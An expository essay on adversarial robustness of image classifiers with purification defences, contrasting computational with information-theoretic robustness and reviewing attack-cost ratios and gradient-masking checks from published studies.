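Evaluators who spend days attacking a slow defence may still find adversarial examples. The last premise of the Defense-GAN argument is that a model this hard to attack with gradients is robust. This depends on whether "robust" means that no adversarial example exists within the attacker's limit, or that examples exist but take too much computation to find.

### Two meanings of "robust"

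Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, call the first property information-theoretic robustness and the second computational robustness. Researchers working on certified defences try to prove information-theoretic robustness for individual inputs, by showing that the classifier gives the right label to every input within some distance of the original. Such a proof holds however much computing power the attacker has.

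Garg and colleagues define the second property with a game, as cryptographers do. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh input x with its label y, and gives both to an attacker. The attacker can query the classifier and draw more examples, and wins by returning a version of x within the limit that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if no efficient attacker wins with a probability noticeably above R. An attacker is efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

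A classifier's robust accuracy can be much lower against an attacker with unlimited time than against an efficient one. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker with unlimited time could raise that to 90%, and no efficient attacker could raise it at all. Its robust accuracy is then 10% against the unlimited attacker and 95% against efficient ones.

### The ten-second objection

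Athalye and colleagues accept only the first meaning. They write that if it takes one second to find an adversarial example for one defence and ten seconds for another that is equally robust, "the robustness has not increased". They consider it meaningless to cap the attacker's computing power artificially, for instance at fewer than several thousand attack steps, because a threat model shouldn't contain unrealistic constraints.

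The ten-second example is closer to a definition than an argument, since it assumes that the two defences are equally robust. Their other requirement, that a strong defence must withstand future as well as existing attacks within its threat model, is more persuasive. A measured attack time is only the time taken by the best attack anyone has tried, and a better algorithm can reduce it without any change to the defence.

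One example is a defence by Xie and co-authors, which randomly rescales an image and then pads it with zeros at a random position. The designers tested an attack on a small set of these random patterns, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". The sizes they used give 12,528 combinations of scale and position, but an attacker doesn't have to go through them all. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the patterns and reduced accuracy to zero.

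### When delay is useful

Much of security consists of making attacks slow. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools, and cryptographers rate ciphers by how many operations it takes to break them. A burglar with unlimited time can open any safe, but the rating is still useful if a guard comes round every half hour.

Some attackers have limits of this kind too. Someone altering live video has to finish before the next frame. Someone who can reach a classifier only through a rate-limited online service may run out of queries before a random search succeeds. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message can't spend 18 minutes of GPU time on each image, as the exact-gradient attack on DiffPure did. If a defender replaces the purifier every week, attackers may have to start again each time.

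A long loop is easiest to justify when the attacker has a deadline. An attacker can average over many random runs in parallel but must take the attack steps one after another, and the loop's own steps are also sequential. If the attack needs 100 steps and each gradient takes four times as long as a forward run, the attack takes at least 400 times as long as one purification, however many graphics cards the attacker has. For a one-second purification, the minimum is nearly seven minutes, and doubling the length of the loop doubles it.

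None of these limits applies to every attacker. A white-box attacker can run a private copy of the system, so query limits don't matter. Replacing the purifier means training a new one, and adversarial images made for the old one may still work. Many attackers have no deadline, because they can prepare an uploaded photograph or a sticker for a road sign weeks in advance. The 400-fold minimum applies only to exact gradients, so an attacker who replaces the loop with a shorter approximation can finish sooner.

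A claim that a defence delays attackers needs its own threat model, which states the attacker's hardware, time and access. For example, others can test the claim that no attacker with one graphics card can break the defence within an hour, and that much delay may be enough for some applications.

### What a longer loop does to each side's costs

By cryptography's demanding standard, a computational barrier should make the attacker's work grow much faster than the defender's. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and hardly changes the work of encrypting a message. Going from 64 bits to 128 multiplies the attacker's search by about 2 × 10¹⁹, while the defender's work grows by a small factor at most.

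For a purification loop, the attacker's work is easy to estimate. An attack with N steps that averages each gradient over K random runs needs N × K gradients. If each gradient takes c times as much computation as one forward run, the whole attack costs

N × K × c purifications.

Du and colleagues used 100 steps and 20 runs. If c is 4, the low end of the earlier estimate, their attack takes as much compute as 8,000 purifications. The attacker therefore uses 8,000 times as much compute per image as a defender who purifies each image once. The ratio falls to 160 if the defender averages over 50 runs, as Du and colleagues did in scoring, and to about 53 with the 150 runs the energy-based defence originally used.

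L, the number of steps in the loop, again cancels out of these ratios, because a longer loop multiplies the attacker's and the defender's compute by the same factor.

These are operation counts, and actual running times can differ. For the energy-based defence, attacking an image took only about 29 times as long as scoring it. The scoring time may cover both the original and the altered image, which would put the ratio for a single image closer to 58.

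L could still affect the ratio indirectly, because the attacker would need more steps or more runs if a longer loop made the gradients noisier or the loss more rugged. But the smooth energy-based defence has a 1,500-step loop, and the same 100 steps and 20 runs were enough to break it.

The defender also has to spend compute on every input, while the attacker spends it only on the images worth attacking. Suppose a service classifies a million images a day and averages over 50 runs for each, which takes 50 million purifications. Making the loop ten times as long adds compute equivalent to 450 million of the original purifications to the service's daily load, and 72,000 to an attack on one image.

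An attacker who finds an adversarial image can reuse it. If they submit it 1,000 times, the computation used to find it averages out to the equivalent of eight purifications per use. Because the defence is random, the image won't work every time, but it often does. When Du and colleagues purified their altered images again with fresh noise, DiffPure labelled fewer than half of them correctly. The attacker can also send the image to every other service that uses the same purifier and classifier.

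Slowing both sides by the same factor can still help the defender if the attacker has vastly more work to do. Websites, for example, store passwords using deliberately slow functions, which slow each login and each of a thief's guesses equally. If a password takes a trillion guesses to find and each takes a tenth of a second, the search lasts about 3,000 years on one processor, while the user waits a tenth of a second. But when the attacker does only 160 times as much work as the defender, a defender who spends ten seconds on every image makes the attacker work for less than half an hour.

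### Robustness based on hard problems

A classifier can meet the cryptographic standard in at least one artificial case. Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that is vulnerable to small changes and build a related task from it. Each input in the new task has three parts:

- the original data, such as an image;
- a short digital signature of that data, made with a secret key that is then thrown away;
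- the public key for checking the signature, stored in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even if someone alters part of it.

The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier labels the image as before. Otherwise, it rejects the input.

An attacker who changes the image needs a new signature to match. Forging one is infeasible for an efficient attacker, even one who has seen a valid signature on the original image. Substituting their own key pair would also fail, because the error-correcting code would undo the change unless they altered more of the input than the limit allows. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked, and because the signature is short, the forged input would still be close to the original. Adversarial examples therefore exist, but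 no efficient attacker can find them if the signature scheme is secure.

Nothing in this classifier is secret, so giving the attacker its full code should make no difference. Garg and colleagues also give a version that always outputs a label instead of rejecting suspicious inputs. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, but attackers with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time, which is chance level on a task with two labels.

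This security comes from the signatures, which ordinary photographs don't have. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their task may look ad hoc and leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification.

An earlier paper, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018), found a setting where computational hardness can't help at all. Each input has n components, drawn independently, and the size of a change is the number of components it alters. If a classifier has some constant error rate on ordinary inputs, even one in a thousand, an efficient attacker can make it wrong on nearly every input by changing roughly √n components. For an input with 10,000 components, √n is 100, although the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

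The attack only queries the classifier and makes no assumptions about how it works. It should therefore work just as well on a classifier with a deterministic loop in front, though each query would take longer in proportion to L. But the theorem doesn't cover photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related, or L∞ limits, which restrict how much each pixel can change rather than how many pixels can change.

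Defence loops have no security proof like Garg and colleagues' reduction, which shows that anyone who could efficiently fool their classifier could also efficiently forge signatures. A similar proof for Defense-GAN would have to show that finding adversarial examples through the loop solves a problem believed to be hard. A defence has to be hard to attack on almost every image, so it isn't enough that gradient descent on a neural network can be hard in the worst case.

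Conversely, Garg and colleagues proved that if efficient attackers succeed less often than unlimited ones, and the task's inputs are easy to generate, then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient algorithm can find. If such formulas exist, then P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Any proof of computational robustness beyond information-theoretic robustness must therefore rest on an unproven assumption, as cryptography does. A designer who says that a loop's adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find is making a claim this strong, and the evidence so far is failed attacks.

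### Telling the two apart

Evaluators can run the attack for longer and check whether accuracy keeps falling. If it does, at least part of the apparent robustness is delay. If accuracy levels off above zero, the remaining images may be robust, or the attack may be stuck.

Different attacks can get stuck on different images, so Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if it survives every attack. Two attacks might each leave 60% of the images correctly classified, but if they never succeed on the same image, only 20% survive both. Athalye and colleagues also say that if the designers change a defence after testing it, an adaptive attack has to account for the new version.

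In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied several such checks to purifiers that compress an image and rebuild it. Most of these purifiers make a single pass through an encoder and a decoder, so they are much quicker to attack than a diffusion model. Räber and colleagues argued that the best of these purifiers are hard to attack because their reconstructions are realistic, not because their gradients are masked. A realistic compressor replaces the detail it discarded with invented detail that looks natural, such as leaf texture on a tree.

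Their main evidence comes from CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable realism setting. They placed it in front of a standard ImageNet classifier and attacked it with exact gradients, using 5,000 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 | 46.14 | 62.02 |
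| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 | 1.70 | 7.46 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

High realism clearly helps, partly because the classifier does better on realistic reconstructions even without an attack. That doesn't explain the whole advantage, because at a limit of 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism setting kept 31% of its original accuracy and the low-realism setting kept 17%.

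However, much of the apparent robustness under the ten-step attack was delay. Increasing the attack to 400 steps cut the high-realism figure from 36.10% to 19.22% at 4/255, and by almost three quarters at 8/255. Räber and colleagues used ten steps by default in most of their other tests, so those results probably overstate robustness too. At 4/255, the last doubling of the step count lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so this particular attack had nearly reached its limit.

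They ran four main checks for masked gradients:

- **Larger limits.** At 16/255 and 400 steps, high-realism CRDR kept only 1.30% accuracy, so the gradients carry useful information. That doesn't rule out some masking at smaller limits.
- **Random gradients.** Another compressor, Hyperprior, kept 78.92% accuracy at 4/255 after 400 steps. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random noise, accuracy was 79.22%, so the real gradient had been no better than noise.
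- **Substitute gradients.** They trained a separate network to imitate each compressor and used its gradient on the backward pass. This cut Hyperprior's accuracy to 0.98%. Against high-realism CRDR at 4/255, it left 47.62%, so the exact gradient was the better guide.
- **The shape of the loss.** They plotted the loss around an attacked image. It varied about six times as much with CRDR as with the bare classifier, but slightly less at high realism than at low.

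Against high-realism CRDR at 16/255, the attack with the substitute gradient left 7.98% accuracy, compared with 13.93% for the exact gradient. The difference probably came from the number of steps, though Räber and colleagues attributed it to masking at large limits. The substitute attack ran for 100 steps and the exact one for only ten. In the longer tests, 100 steps with the exact gradient left 2.54%.

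The checks suggest that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference between high and low realism. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that the resistance is not due to gradient masking. Both settings still show some masking, as Räber and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper.

They also tested repeated JPEG compression, a simple defence loop. They had reported in an earlier paper that compressing an image several times strengthened the defence. This time they varied the number of JPEG rounds in the defence separately from the number the attacker differentiated through, and limited the attacker's perturbation to 8/255.

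| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attack | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 69.92% | 67.92% |
| 50 | 10 | 69.92% | 58.76% |
| 50 | 1 | 69.92% | 7.10% |
| 1 | 1 | 71.54% | 5.50% |
| 1 | 25 | 71.54% | 68.14% |
| None | 25 | 80.64% | 78.94% |

Accuracy under attack depended almost entirely on how many rounds of the defence the attacker differentiated through. An attacker who differentiated through all 50 rounds barely affected the 50-round defence, but one who differentiated through a single round broke it. Differentiating through 25 rounds made the attack so weak that it hardly worked even on a classifier with no defence.

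This is the kind of controlled test that the Defense-GAN paper lacked. The longer loop added almost no robustness and only made the most obvious attack less effective. JPEG rounds its numbers, so the attacker has to use an approximate derivative for each pass, and the errors probably build up over many passes. The attacker can substitute one pass for 50 because compressing an already compressed image changes it very little. A loop that keeps changing the image, such as diffusion, may not allow such a shortcut.

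The strongest attack on repeated CRDR compression also differentiated through fewer rounds than the defence used. But extra rounds helped this defence modestly under the weaker attacks, so more of its robustness may be real.

High realism also didn't help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put repeated CRDR compression in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, and all of them became less accurate, with and without an attack. At 4/255, they lost four to six points. The compressor may discard details that these models rely on.

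Räber and colleagues didn't repeat their experiments with different random seeds, and they left out diffusion-based compressors, which produce the most realistic images, because attacking them would have taken too much computation. They did attack a diffusion purifier shortened to nine steps, starting from 64 images it classified correctly. The attack took two days on two Nvidia A100 graphics cards, and accuracy averaged 28.1% over its second half.
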